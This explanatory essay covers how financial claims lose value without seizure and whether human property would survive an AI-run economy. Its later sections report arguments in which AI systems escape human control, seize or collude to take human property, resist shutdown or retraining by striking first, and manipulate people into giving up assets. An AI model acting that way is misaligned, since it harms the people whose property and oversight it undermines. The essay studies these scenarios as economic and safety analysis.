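# Dilution, Inflation and Financial Repression: How Passive Owners Lose Value Without Seizure

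## How an owner can lose value and keep legal title

Apart from their homes, much of what households own is claims on other people and on companies: bank deposits, bonds, shares, and pensions funded by bonds and shares. Such a claim can lose most of its value while the holder remains its legal owner. A company can sell new shares cheaply to its founder. A government can let inflation exceed the interest rate on its bonds while forbidding savers to move their money abroad.

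Economists and lawyers usually study share dilution, inflation, financial repression and capital controls separately, but all four take value from passive owners, who hold a financial claim and neither run the enterprise nor set the rules that govern the claim. Share dilution is the fall in a holder's percentage of a company when new shares go to others. Financial repression is the use of rules that hold interest rates below the market level and keep savers in the assets that pay those rates. Capital controls are legal limits on moving money across a border or between currencies.

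Legal title is the recognised right to an asset, whatever the asset is worth. Seizure ends the owner's title by taking the asset, as when a state nationalises an oil field. Erosion is a loss of value caused by other people's decisions or rules while the owner keeps title. A company also becomes worth less when its customers leave, but that is ordinary bad luck rather than seizure or erosion.

### What a deposit, a bond and a share entitle the holder to

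A house or a gold bar is useful in itself, but a financial asset depends on someone keeping a promise. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction by McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), defines financial assets as claims on someone else, so one person's financial asset is always another's debt. The asset's value therefore depends on what the other party does and on the money in which that party pays.

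When a customer deposits money, the bank owns it and owes the customer the same sum, plus any agreed interest. A bond is a similar promise from a company or a government, usually to pay a stated amount on stated dates. Both are nominal claims, which are rights to a fixed sum of money regardless of what it will buy. Germany after the First World War is an extreme case. Something that cost one mark in 1918 cost over 300 billion marks in 1923, according to McLeay and colleagues. Someone with a bond for 1,000 marks still had a legal right to 1,000 marks, but that sum now bought almost nothing.

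A share is a real claim, which means it entitles the holder to a fraction of a company rather than a fixed sum of money. If all prices double, the money value of the company's factories may roughly double too. But the holder can demand little. According to *Stocks*, an explainer on the American government's site for investors, common stock carries a vote at shareholder meetings and a right to receive dividends, and in a bankruptcy its holders get whatever is left after bondholders and preferred stockholders are paid.

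Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the dividend provision allows directors to declare dividends but does not require them to. Directors may also issue more shares at any time, up to the number that the company's founding certificate allows, and their judgment of the value of what the company receives in exchange is conclusive unless there is actual fraud. Existing holders have no right to buy the new shares first unless the certificate expressly grants it. The same statute makes shares the holder's personal property, and none of these decisions changes that. However, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, and the certificate cannot excuse a director from paying damages for breaching it.

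A single owner who controls the board in effect holds these powers. Public bodies hold them over deposits and bonds. *Money creation in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) explains that the amount of money in an economy ultimately depends on the central bank, which normally works by setting interest rates. A treasury chooses how much to borrow and on what terms, and at times it has also had a large say over the central bank. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2011) describes a wartime agreement under which the US Federal Reserve supported the price of government securities to keep their yields at levels the Treasury had set, from 3/8 percent on 90-day bills to at most 2.5 percent on the longest taxable bonds. The support continued after the war until an accord ended it in March 1951. Regulators can limit the interest banks pay and require institutions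 to hold certain assets. In the United States, Regulation Q barred banks from paying any interest on demand deposits and capped the interest on savings accounts, while in many countries rules described as prudential made pension funds hold government debt.

### A claim as a product of three factors

A simple product shows where each of these powers bites:

value of a claim = the holder's fraction of the asset × the asset's real value × the part the holder can actually withdraw or spend

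For a share, the asset is the company. For a deposit or a bond, the asset is the sum of money due. The holder is owed the whole sum, so the holder's fraction is one, and the real value of the asset is that sum divided by the price level.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Factor under attack |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to others for less than they are worth | Board, controlling owner | Fraction |
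| Profits or assets moved from the company to its controlling owner | Controlling owner | Real value |
| Inflation, for deposits and bonds | Central bank, sometimes under pressure from the treasury | Real value |
| Caps on interest rates | Regulator, central bank, treasury | Growth of the real value |
| Capital controls, frozen accounts | Treasury, regulator | Part the holder can withdraw or spend |
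| Dividends withheld for years | Board | Part the holder can withdraw or spend |

The rows simplify these cases. A share issue lowers the old holders' fraction, but it also brings in money that raises the real value of the whole, so whether the old holders lose depends on the price the new ones pay. Withheld dividends need not hurt much if the shares trade on an exchange, because holders can also make money from a rise in price, as *Stocks*, a guide from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, points out. A minority holder in a family firm, with no dividend and no buyer, is much worse off. The third factor for that holder may be close to zero even while the firm prospers.

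A claim can also become harder to turn into cash even as its stated terms improve. In 1951 the US Treasury offered holders of marketable bonds paying 2.5 percent an exchange into bonds that paid 2.75 percent and ran for 29.5 years but could not be sold on a market. William McChesney Martin Jr., an Assistant Secretary of the Treasury, told the Federal Reserve's policy committee that the offer was "an attempt to lock up as much as possible of these longer-term issues," according to minutes quoted by Reinhart and Sbrancia.

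The factors multiply, so modest cuts can together cause a large loss. Suppose a holder's fraction of a company falls by a fifth, the company's real value falls by a fifth, and new rules let the holder take out only four-fifths of what remains. The claim is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of what it was, a loss of almost half.

### Three meanings of "loss"

An absolute loss means the claim buys less than before. A relative loss means the claim is a smaller share of all wealth than before, even if it buys more. A return shortfall is the gap between what the claim earned and what it would have earned at a free market price.

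The three measures can give very different results for the same holder. Suppose Maria's claims are worth $100,000 in an economy with total wealth of $10 million, so she owns 1 percent of it. Twenty years later, after adjusting for inflation, her claims are worth $300,000 and total wealth is $100 million. Maria has made a large absolute gain, since she can buy three times as much as before. But she now owns 0.3 percent of total wealth, a relative loss of 70 percent. If a free market would have brought her to $500,000, she also has a return shortfall of $200,000. Whether Maria has done well depends on what she wants the money for. She is far better off if she wants food, medicine and a warm house, but her share of total wealth is what matters if she hopes to outbid other people for a particular stretch of coast or have a say in how the economy is run.

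For savers the relevant quantity is the real interest rate, the interest rate after inflation is taken off. With a nominal rate *i*, inflation π and a real rate *r*, the exact relation is

1 + r = (1 + i) / (1 + π)

A deposit that pays 3 percent while prices rise 2 percent earns about 1 percent in real terms. If a free market would have paid 5 percent, the saver still gains purchasing power, but about two percentage points a year less than the market would have provided. If inflation rises to 6 percent while the deposit rate stays at 3, the real return is about minus 2.8 percent, and the saver loses purchasing power. Reinhart and Sbrancia make the same distinction, treating any rate held below the market rate as a saving for the borrowing government. They use "liquidation" for the special case in which the real rate is negative and the debt itself shrinks in real terms.

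Some of the three measures are harder to establish than others. Measuring an absolute loss requires only a price index, though the index can mislead when price controls hide inflation. Measuring a relative loss requires an estimate of all wealth. Measuring a return shortfall requires a free market rate, which nobody can observe under controls, so any figure for the shortfall assumes what that rate would have been.

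Much of the disagreement about human property in an AI economy comes from writers using different measures. The predictions that human owners will lose nearly everything and that they will be rich could both be true of Maria, if the first refers to her share of the total and the second to what she can buy.

### Why "expropriation" is a disputed word

Under international law, a state that expropriates a foreign investor has to pay compensation. *"Indirect Expropriation" and the "Right to Regulate" in International Investment Law* (Yannaca-Small, 2004), a survey for the OECD, distinguishes direct expropriation, by transfer of title or physical seizure, from indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps title but loses the use or benefit of the property. The tribunal that heard American claims against Iran after the 1979 revolution recognized indirect expropriation in the case of Starrett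 Housing, after the Iranian government had appointed managers to run the company's housing project. The tribunal held that the company's rights had become so useless that they must count as expropriated, even though it kept formal title.

The same tribunal rejected Sea-Land's complaint about its Iranian bank account because the account still existed and the company could draw on it in rials. That reasoning offers little to a depositor whose balance is intact but buys almost nothing. A draft convention that two Harvard scholars wrote in 1961 explicitly classed losses from "a general change in the value of currency" as not wrongful. By contrast, when Costa Rica took a 30-kilometre stretch of land in 1978 for a nature reserve, arbitrators held in 2000 that the good purpose did not reduce the compensation due. An owner whose property is seized may therefore end up with more than a saver does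 after a long inflation.

Writers on corporate finance use the word more freely. In *Tunnelling*, Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000) apply it to controlling shareholders who shift assets out of a company or enlarge their own stake through dilutive share issues. They stress that courts in rich countries have found much of this legal.

Acts that reduce the value of an owner's property without taking title can be hard to classify because they also have ordinary purposes. Companies sell shares to pay off debt or build plants. Central banks accept some inflation to soften a recession. Even the American limits on deposit interest had a respectable justification, that banks had made the financial system unstable by competing too hard for deposits.

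A test of intent depends on whether the decision-makers meant to take value from the passive owner or would have done the same thing on the same terms for some other reason. The notes to a 1967 OECD draft convention took this approach, covering measures whose purpose was to wrongfully deprive owners of the substance of their rights. A test of effect depends on how much of the claim's value the owner has lost, regardless of motive. The Iran tribunal leaned this way in Tippetts, where it gave the government's intent less weight than the effect of its measures on the owner.

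A French case described by Johnson and colleagues shows how much courts can differ in protecting minority shareholders. The Peronnet family controlled a company, SARL Peronnet, in which an outside firm, SAICO, held a minority stake. The family set up a second company that it owned entirely, had it build a warehouse, and leased the warehouse to SARL Peronnet, whose rent paid off the building loan. SAICO sued, arguing that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to SARL Peronnet. The court ruled for the family because it found a legitimate business purpose, sales had grown, and SAICO had benefited too. It did not consider whether the rent was fair, which an American or British court would probably have examined first. In terms of the three losses, the judges looked for an absolute loss and found none, while SAICO's complaint was about a return shortfall.

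Neither test is satisfactory alone. Purpose is hard to establish because motives are mixed and easy to disguise, and a controlling owner can nearly always find some business reason. The record sometimes helps. Reinhart and Sbrancia argue that policymakers of the 1940s knew beforehand what inflation and capped rates would do to the war debt, and they point to Keynes, who was already writing about inflation as a tax gatherer in 1940. The effect test catches too much. *Can Regulatory Freedom Justify Indirect Expropriation in Investment Arbitration* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2019) covers a meeting of specialists where participants objected that almost any regulation does some damage, and that the same measure hurts an undiversified business more than a diversified one. In Yannaca-Small's reading of the cases, most tribunals weigh both effect and purpose. "Erosion" and "seizure" are more useful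 words for comparing outcomes because they describe what happened to the value and the title without judging whether anyone did wrong.

Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes a hope Millidge often hears, that as AI systems take over the work, humanity will become a rentier class that contributes little and lives well on the returns to its capital. Millidge thinks this is possible but doubts it would happen by default in a competitive AI economy. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that instead assumes everyone has equally good AI investment advice and all existing capital grows at the same rate, so no owner falls behind another.

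Suppose AI systems do most of the work in an economy and run most of its firms, while people still hold legal title to much of its capital. Would their property hold its value, lose it gradually, or be seized?

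## The view that human claims would shrink while title stays intact

If AI systems did most of the work, what people own would matter far more than it does now, because wages would be a small part of all income. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of national income falls toward zero. Wages need not fall to zero, since they settle at what it would cost to have computers do the same work, but nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, especially computing power.

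People might own all of that capital at the start, suffer no theft, and still end up with a tiny part of the world's wealth. Beren Millidge's essay on capital ownership argues this in detail, using the history of Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the industrial revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries it had at most a minor role, and in many countries this change was peaceful. Millidge's reasons for the decline can be judged separately from the historical question of whether the aristocrats really did so badly.

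### Why owners of the old capital fall behind

Before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland, with roughly predictable yields. Factories, mines and railways earned much more and could expand in ways that an estate could not. Industrialists who started with little therefore overtook the landowners, who had held nearly all the wealth. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps including ownership of computing power and AI minds. Owners of today's assets would have to move into the new ones before anyone knew which would matter.

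The natural remedy is to buy a little of everything. An index fund does this for the established firms on its list, but in a technological upheaval much of the growth comes from firms too new to be included. Venture capital funds invest in young companies, but outsiders have trouble getting into them, and a saver who invests through a pension fund pays a chain of middlemen. Some of the best new firms hardly need investors. Many industrialists began with a small loan for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of its profits.

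Suppose instead that humans own all the capital and act as a single seller, so every AI-run firm has to get it from them. Millidge argues that the owners would still not capture all the gains, because they would not know how much each customer could pay. In an example with invented figures, three AI-run firms each want to rent the same kind of machine, which would earn the first firm $120, the second $150 and the third $300. The owners cannot tell which firm is which, so they do best by charging everyone $120, which brings in $360. They would lose one customer at $150 and two at $300, and either price would bring in only $300. The firms therefore keep $210 of the $570 that the machines earn, or 37 percent, and can invest it for themselves.

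Feudal landlords could take almost the whole surplus in rent because farm yields were predictable and tenants were much alike. A landlord dealing with a factory builder had little idea what the site would earn, so it was harder to set a rent that captured most of the surplus. Human investors also compete with one another, which lowers the price of capital and leaves more of the gains with the firms that use it.

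Owners also have less control over their companies than their title suggests. Managers know the business well and have strong reasons to focus on it, while a shareholder with stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Shareholders can mostly only prevent the worst abuses. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster, know more and coordinate better than people do. Humans might then lose practical control of the economy well before they lose most of their share of it.

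Only this last problem involves erosion, since a managing AI could make decisions at the shareholders' expense. The new industries and the missed investments would shrink the shareholders' share of total wealth without any such decision. Similarly, a landowner whose neighbour builds a steel mill has a smaller share of the area's wealth but as much land as before.

Millidge's argument also depends on whom the AI systems work for. If human investors had loyal AI advisers as capable as any AI they dealt with, the investors would no longer be the less informed party. They could price their capital better and watch managers more closely. The gap in knowledge harms them only if some capable AI systems work for themselves, or for a few people who do not share.

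### How fast a leak reduces the human share

Millidge's last point is that if the old owners capture less than 100 percent of the value in a growing economy, their share shrinks geometrically. In the essay's example, they lose 1 percent of "value" per round. This could mean 1 percent of all value or 1 percent of new value, and their share would fall at very different speeds in the two cases.

If 1 percent of all human wealth passes to AI owners each round, the human share falls to 0.99ⁿ of its original size after *n* rounds, halving in about 69 rounds.

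Now suppose only new value leaks. Let all capital grow by a factor G each round, and let λ be the part of the growth on human capital that ends up with AI owners. Human wealth H then becomes

H × [1 + (1 − λ)(G − 1)]

while total wealth is multiplied by G. Dividing one by the other, the human share is multiplied each round by

1 − λ(G − 1)/G

If total wealth doubles each round, G is 2 and the multiplier is 1 − λ/2.

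| Part of new human gains that leaks | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after 10 doublings, starting from 100% | Human wealth after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 95% | 974 times the start |
| 10% | 13.5 | 60% | 613 times the start |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.6% | 58 times the start |

On this second version, a 1 percent leak is harmless. An economy that had doubled 138 times would be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size, so something else would determine what happens to human property long before then. A 50 percent leak is not harmless, because 2.4 doublings take only about 56 years at 3 percent annual growth and a little over six years at 30 percent. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of the value in today's economy and did so in the industrial revolution too, which would put the leak above 50 percent.

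But the wealth lost in those historical cases went to other people. The industrialists who overtook the landowners were human, and so are the founders who get rich today. High turnover among human fortunes therefore doesn't show how much wealth would leave human hands altogether. That would happen only if AI systems owned assets, or controlled them so completely that the human owner's title hardly counted.

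If the law forbids AI systems from owning property, λ is zero on paper. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi thinks such a ban would make it very hard for AI systems to operate and trade. If the law does let them own capital, thezvi expects them to end up with all of it, even while human titles remain valid. Guive Assadi, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, supports property rights for AI systems, partly because these would give them a stake in the legal system.

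Millidge would rather prevent the leak by not building AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. He says there is little direct economic incentive to build them because obedient systems are more useful, which weakens the case that a large leak would happen by default. But he thinks a few such systems would probably appear anyway, through research, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy, and that their escape from human control is likely inevitable in the long run.

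The formula also assumes that nothing flows back from AI owners to people. Suppose a part μ of the AI owners' gains does return each round, as rent, taxes or gifts. The human share then stops falling when the two flows balance, at

μ / (λ + μ)

With λ at 50 percent and μ at 5 percent, people's share of all wealth settles at about 9 percent, which would be an enormous fortune in an economy a thousand times richer. A modest tax can therefore keep their share from shrinking toward nothing, as long as somebody keeps collecting it.

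Millidge is fairly optimistic about living standards. Assuming peace and ordinary economic growth, Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now during a transition lasting many decades or even centuries. The essay compares them with the descendants of aristocrats: a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago. So the predicted loss is relative. If only new value leaks, human wealth cannot fall, since even λ = 100 percent would leave it unchanged.

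### How a smaller share could buy fewer necessities

Human wealth could still buy less if the things people need became more expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a relative and an absolute version of what could happen. In the relative version, people keep considerable purchasing power and the economy booms, but a growing share of its activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

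The absolute version would happen mainly through competition for land, energy and raw materials. AI systems need all three, and so do people, for food, housing and heat. If an AI-run firm can earn more from a field by covering it with solar panels than a farmer can by growing wheat, the firm will outbid the farmer. If this happens often enough, food becomes expensive even while total output grows. Kulveit and colleagues call this inflation in basic resources. It differs from the inflation that ruined German bondholders, when money lost value against goods in general. Here some goods become more expensive relative to others, which can happen even with a stable currency.

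The relative loss from leakage could become an absolute one for goods in fixed supply, such as land near a city. If the price of that land rises in step with total wealth, the amount people can afford depends only on their share of that wealth. With a 50 percent leak, ten doublings of total wealth leave them 58 times as rich, but the land costs 1,024 times as much, so they can buy about 5.6 percent of what they could at the start.

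Few necessities behave quite like that. High prices for energy or metals encourage more production, and an economy full of capable AI systems ought to be good at producing more. With a leak of half, human wealth grows by 50 percent each time the economy doubles, so a necessity becomes less affordable only if its price, relative to other prices, rises by more than 50 percent per doubling. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how fast these prices would rise. Their argument shows that the outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

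The effect also depends on what people own. A family with a farm and a paid-off house gains when AI firms bid up land, and can stay put or sell at a high price. Tenants lose, as do savers whose wealth is in deposits and bonds. Even this family might have to leave if the government taxed land at its market value and a data centre operator would pay far more for the plot.

If human customers account for a tiny part of spending, producers may also stop maintaining the supply chains for resource-intensive human goods, and some necessities could become unavailable at any price people can afford. Other goods, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might be almost free. An absolute loss would then be hard to see in the statistics, because a price index that averages cheap entertainment with expensive food could make people appear richer while they were going hungry.

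All of this requires AI demand that does not ultimately serve people. In ordinary economic models, a firm buys land to make profits for its human owners, who spend them on what they want. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers a different case in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), an essay about how economists model artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, Kulveit argues, their spending should count as consumption. They would then compete with people as consumers as well as within the supply chain. The essay also suggests that people could voluntarily sign away a lot of property. When dealing with far more capable AI systems, they might be like a five-year-old among adults, with wants that others can easily change and a poor idea of what a bargain is worth.

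Millidge does not rule out the absolute version, arguing that humanity's long-run survival will depend on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much they want the same resources as people. AI systems might find it easier to expand into new territory than to price humans out of energy. Millidge broadly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the mechanism but expects a long comfortable period first. The fear predates both works. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 chapter in which the economists Korinek and Stiglitz considered whether fast-multiplying AI could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave humans too weak to defend their property.

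### Whether political power would outlast economic power

Governments could prevent most of these losses by taxing AI owners and giving the money to people. Millidge predicts that human political power on and around Earth will outlast human economic power, and points to the growth of the welfare state as a reason to think governments might do this.

Kulveit is much less hopeful, arguing that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power. thezvi endorses this argument and sets out the sequence. The human shares of capital and of useful capability for violence both go to zero. Threats from people then no longer work, and humans lose control of the state.

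*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why the state might stop responding to its citizens. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials, which has pushed them to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders. If AI systems produced the tax revenue and did the policing, these constraints would disappear. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

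Redistribution could make the problem worse, according to Kulveit and colleagues, because people would live on government payments when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. The tax that keeps the human share at 9 percent in the example above would then last only as long as the government chose.

Their historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income rather than on taxes from their citizens. People there tend to be less involved in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the elites and the army loyal. This is evidence that a government's source of income affects whom it answers to. It is weaker evidence that people would end up poor, since handing out wealth is one way these governments stay in power. Oil wealth also does not always make a government less answerable to its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil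 and has remained one. But every rentier state so far has needed human soldiers and officials, so an AI-run state could disregard its people more than any of them has.

The new holders of power could be people rather than AI systems. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI gives society less reason to care about people and makes existing powers more effective and more entrenched. A saver with an index fund could therefore lose out to the people who control the AI companies and the government.

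Property depends on who has power. Kulveit's 2026 essay describes a property right as often just a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, which has value because the state is able and willing to enforce it. Most economic models assume that it will. Kulveit criticizes *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), which predicts that the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control whole galaxies. In a comment under the essay, Kulveit gives that work's central assumptions about a one in a hundred chance of being true.

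The essay illustrates how such low numbers arise with an analysis that takes the likelier side of ten questions. If each choice has a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6 percent of the time. This calculation treats the questions as independent, which they probably are not, and it applies equally to Kulveit's side of the argument. For human claims to shrink quietly toward nothing, AI systems or a small elite must capture a large part of new wealth, taxes must fail to return enough of it, and everyone must keep respecting human titles that have lost their political protection. The last condition looks especially fragile, because a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop keeping their property records.

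### The absence of inflation, share issues and repression

These writers say little about how companies and governments have reduced the value of passive owners' claims. Millidge uses "dilution" to mean the growth of new capital around the old, and does not discuss new share issues, inflation or financial repression. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resources becoming more expensive and list monetary policy among the powers of government, but they do not consider how a central bank could reduce the value of savings, nor do they discuss share issues or interest-rate caps. Kulveit's 2026 essay covers none of the three methods. thezvi briefly mentions capital controls as something that would help a government collect a wealth tax.

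So in their accounts, people lose mainly because others grow faster or bid higher. A deliberate policy could work much faster. If people lose half of all new gains, the human share takes 2.4 doublings of the economy to halve. A board could halve the shareholders' stake in a single meeting by issuing as many new shares as already existed and selling them to an insider for almost nothing, if no court stopped it.

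## The view that human claims would hold their value

People who live off property would be fairly safe if whoever held power in an AI-run economy still wanted courts to protect owners. Some writers think AI systems would want this, because they would be owners too.

### What owners would gain if their titles still counted

Trammell and Patel argue that the need for workers has kept capital from taking over the economy. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate equipment, each new piece earns less and workers become more valuable. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Under full automation, robots could use the extra equipment, so machines would stay profitable as they multiplied. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, as in Restrepo's model.

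The gains would be very uneven. In the United States, the wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half of the poorer group's assets, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an automated economy would have much use for an ordinary house near Kansas City. Little of that house's price is for the land, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners might therefore gain less than expected from AI firms bidding up land.

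Trammell and Patel only ask what follows if AI replaces labour and ownership goes on working as it does now. Patel has said that they took no position on whether human property rights would survive. thezvi agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several unstated ones, including that people remain the main holders of capital and that others respect their property indefinitely, however much they own. The essay also recommends a high and progressive tax on capital, which would take some of the largest owners' gains.

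### Why AI owners might leave human property alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals of their own earn wages, sign contracts and own land, shares and bonds. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. People might do no useful work and live on rents and dividends. Assadi argues that they would still be safe, because robbing them would endanger everyone else's property, which gives AI systems a reason to respect human titles.

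Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They don't do this partly because they like Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next. Someone who expects to lose a restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean its floors today, so the looters would find less to buy and their own property would be worth less.

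AI owners would face the same problem if they seized human property, since they would hold their own wealth in the same markets. Game theorists call secure property a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect others to. According to Assadi, it doesn't require affection, a balance of military power, or trade between strong and weak. It doesn't depend on human instincts either. Hunter-gatherers have those instincts but little private property, and they may ridicule, shun or kill a good hunter who refuses to share.

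A rough calculation shows when this fear would be strong enough. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If a seizure would wipe out a fraction *d* of the AI owners' existing wealth, it pays them only when

h > d(1 − h)

If people own half of everything, AI owners would gain by seizing that half unless the seizure destroyed all their existing wealth. If people own 9 percent, where their share settled in the earlier example with a modest tax, a panic that cost AI owners 10 percent of their wealth would be just enough to outweigh the gain. So the shrinking share that worries Millidge could make the remaining human property safer. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property almost regardless of what people do, because the systems will earn higher wages and invest them. thezvi warns that if this happens too slowly, AI systems might agree to take human wealth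 while respecting one another's.

The calculation treats AI owners as a single body that shares the loot and the damage. An AI system that could keep the loot while others bore most of the damage from the panic would have a stronger incentive to take it. Assadi suggests that AI systems might police one another for this reason.

The argument also fails if AI systems can switch to another arrangement without losing much. One AI system might get so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone else's work, and it would then have no need to reassure anyone. A runaway improvement in AI software could produce such a system, and in January 2026 Assadi put the chance of that improvement at 5 to 10 percent.

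Alternatively, AI systems might coordinate so well that they could rob humans together without fearing one another. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to make deals when they cannot safely reveal their strength or bind their future selves. Better coordination also need not lead to robbery. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a beach ice cream seller, but it doesn't steal the seller's stock. Assadi expects AI systems to join the economy gradually and work with people in mixed organisations, so "AIs against humans" would be only one of many possible divisions. Denying AI systems rights would make that division more likely, as slavery did between slaves and free people.

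### The evidence from war communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after the 1917 revolution. Under a policy known as war communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and tried to abolish private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two-thirds.

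Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, find that Russian industry eventually stabilised at around 25 percent of its prewar level, close to Assadi's figure. Output per head fell by a fifth from 1913 to 1917 and then halved by 1919. Money wages fell to 4 percent of their real prewar value, a much larger fall than Assadi gives, although workers also lived on barter and on goods that factories gave them instead of pay. An earlier study, *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011), found that Russia had done somewhat better in the world war than previously thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war. This supports Assadi's argument because it puts more of the collapse in the years when property rights disappeared.

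But those years also brought civil war, inflation of more than 20 percent a month and the loss of Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. Harrison and Markevich make two comparisons that help to separate these causes. Output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting, mainly in industries that the state had nationalised early. From 1917 to 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 percent in provinces without any. The attack on property probably explains much of the decline that the fighting does not. It is hard to say how much, because peasants everywhere also had little reason to sell grain when there was almost nothing to buy with the money.

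There is a bigger difficulty in applying this example to passive owners. War communism is strong evidence that robbing people who work reduces output, but much weaker evidence about robbing people who only own. Peasants who expected the Bolsheviks to take their grain sowed less of it. But taking an estate from an aristocrat who only collected rent would not in itself reduce the harvest, and peasant communities took over much of the confiscated land and went on farming. In favour of Assadi's view, the wealth taken from the middle class did little to relieve the shortage of government revenue. AI systems that seized data centres might gain more, though, because the data centres would keep running under new owners.

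### Owners who produce nothing

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, raised much the same objection. Property rights are useful because they give those who can work a reason to do so. If people produced nothing, AI systems could take their property and keep the rules for everyone who did produce something. Productive AI systems would have no reason to think their own property would be taken next.

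Assadi replies that an AI system would eventually stop working too. The argument uses three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, ordered from weakest to strongest, which all do useful work and save money. If B and C propose robbing the humans, A can foresee a day when better systems have replaced it and it lives on its savings, as the humans do. A rule that allows robbing the useless is bad for anyone who plans to retire, and B and C may also expect to become obsolete.

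Filan asked what would happen if the best AI systems knew that nothing would ever replace them. Suppose they made up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AI systems made up the rest and humans did no work. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might respond to a seizure of human property with something like a general strike, or at least demand higher wages, which could cost the strongest systems more than the property was worth. Filan pointed out that the strongest could also seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easy to destroy, so the weaker systems could leave little to steal, and that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small AI systems better.

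Assadi's reply to the main objection depends on an obsolete AI system surviving as a separate owner and caring what happens to its savings. If it were upgraded instead, or regarded its successor as itself, it would have no retirement to protect. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan thinks this would be harder, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, but human brains did not evolve that way.

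People's own behaviour gives some reason to doubt this view. Humans kill pigs without worrying that this sets a bad example for future AI systems. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about that risk, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. Assadi adds that animals never took part in a system of mutual restraint. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk, and so have had the chance to think about the example they set, are not vegetarians.

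### Trade and taxes as reasons to keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have property rights, but for a different reason. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI system whose goals only partly match those of the company that owns it. The company would like to shut it down or retrain it to match better. The system cannot achieve its goals if that happens, so it has reason to resist, and the law supports the company. Each side then has reason to strike first and as hard as possible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some invented payoffs show the structure, with the humans' payoff first:

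| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides attack and get a payoff of 1, when they could have had 3. A treaty would not help. Salib told Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* that nobody could enforce it after a breach, because the judges might all be dead. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which people trade computing time to an AI system for a cancer treatment. This requires AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own what they earn and sue those who harm them.

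Suppose this trade is worth 1 a year to each side and a war would end it for good. After three years, peace has brought each side 6, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so a patient side no longer wants to attack a peaceful partner. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, getting 1 rather than 0.

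The argument depends on people still having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could, even if AI systems became better at everything. An AI system's time might be so valuable that it would pay a person to do a simple job rather than do it itself. thezvi doubts this would last, since a person's work might become worth less than it costs to keep that person alive.

Even if trade continues, it protects workers better than owners. An AI system that kills a useful worker loses the work, but one that seizes computer chips it rents from a human can keep using them without paying rent. Salib also accepts that the basic model doesn't cover AI systems so strong that they have nothing to fear from people. Assadi's argument therefore matters more for owners who do no work, because it doesn't require anyone to need them.

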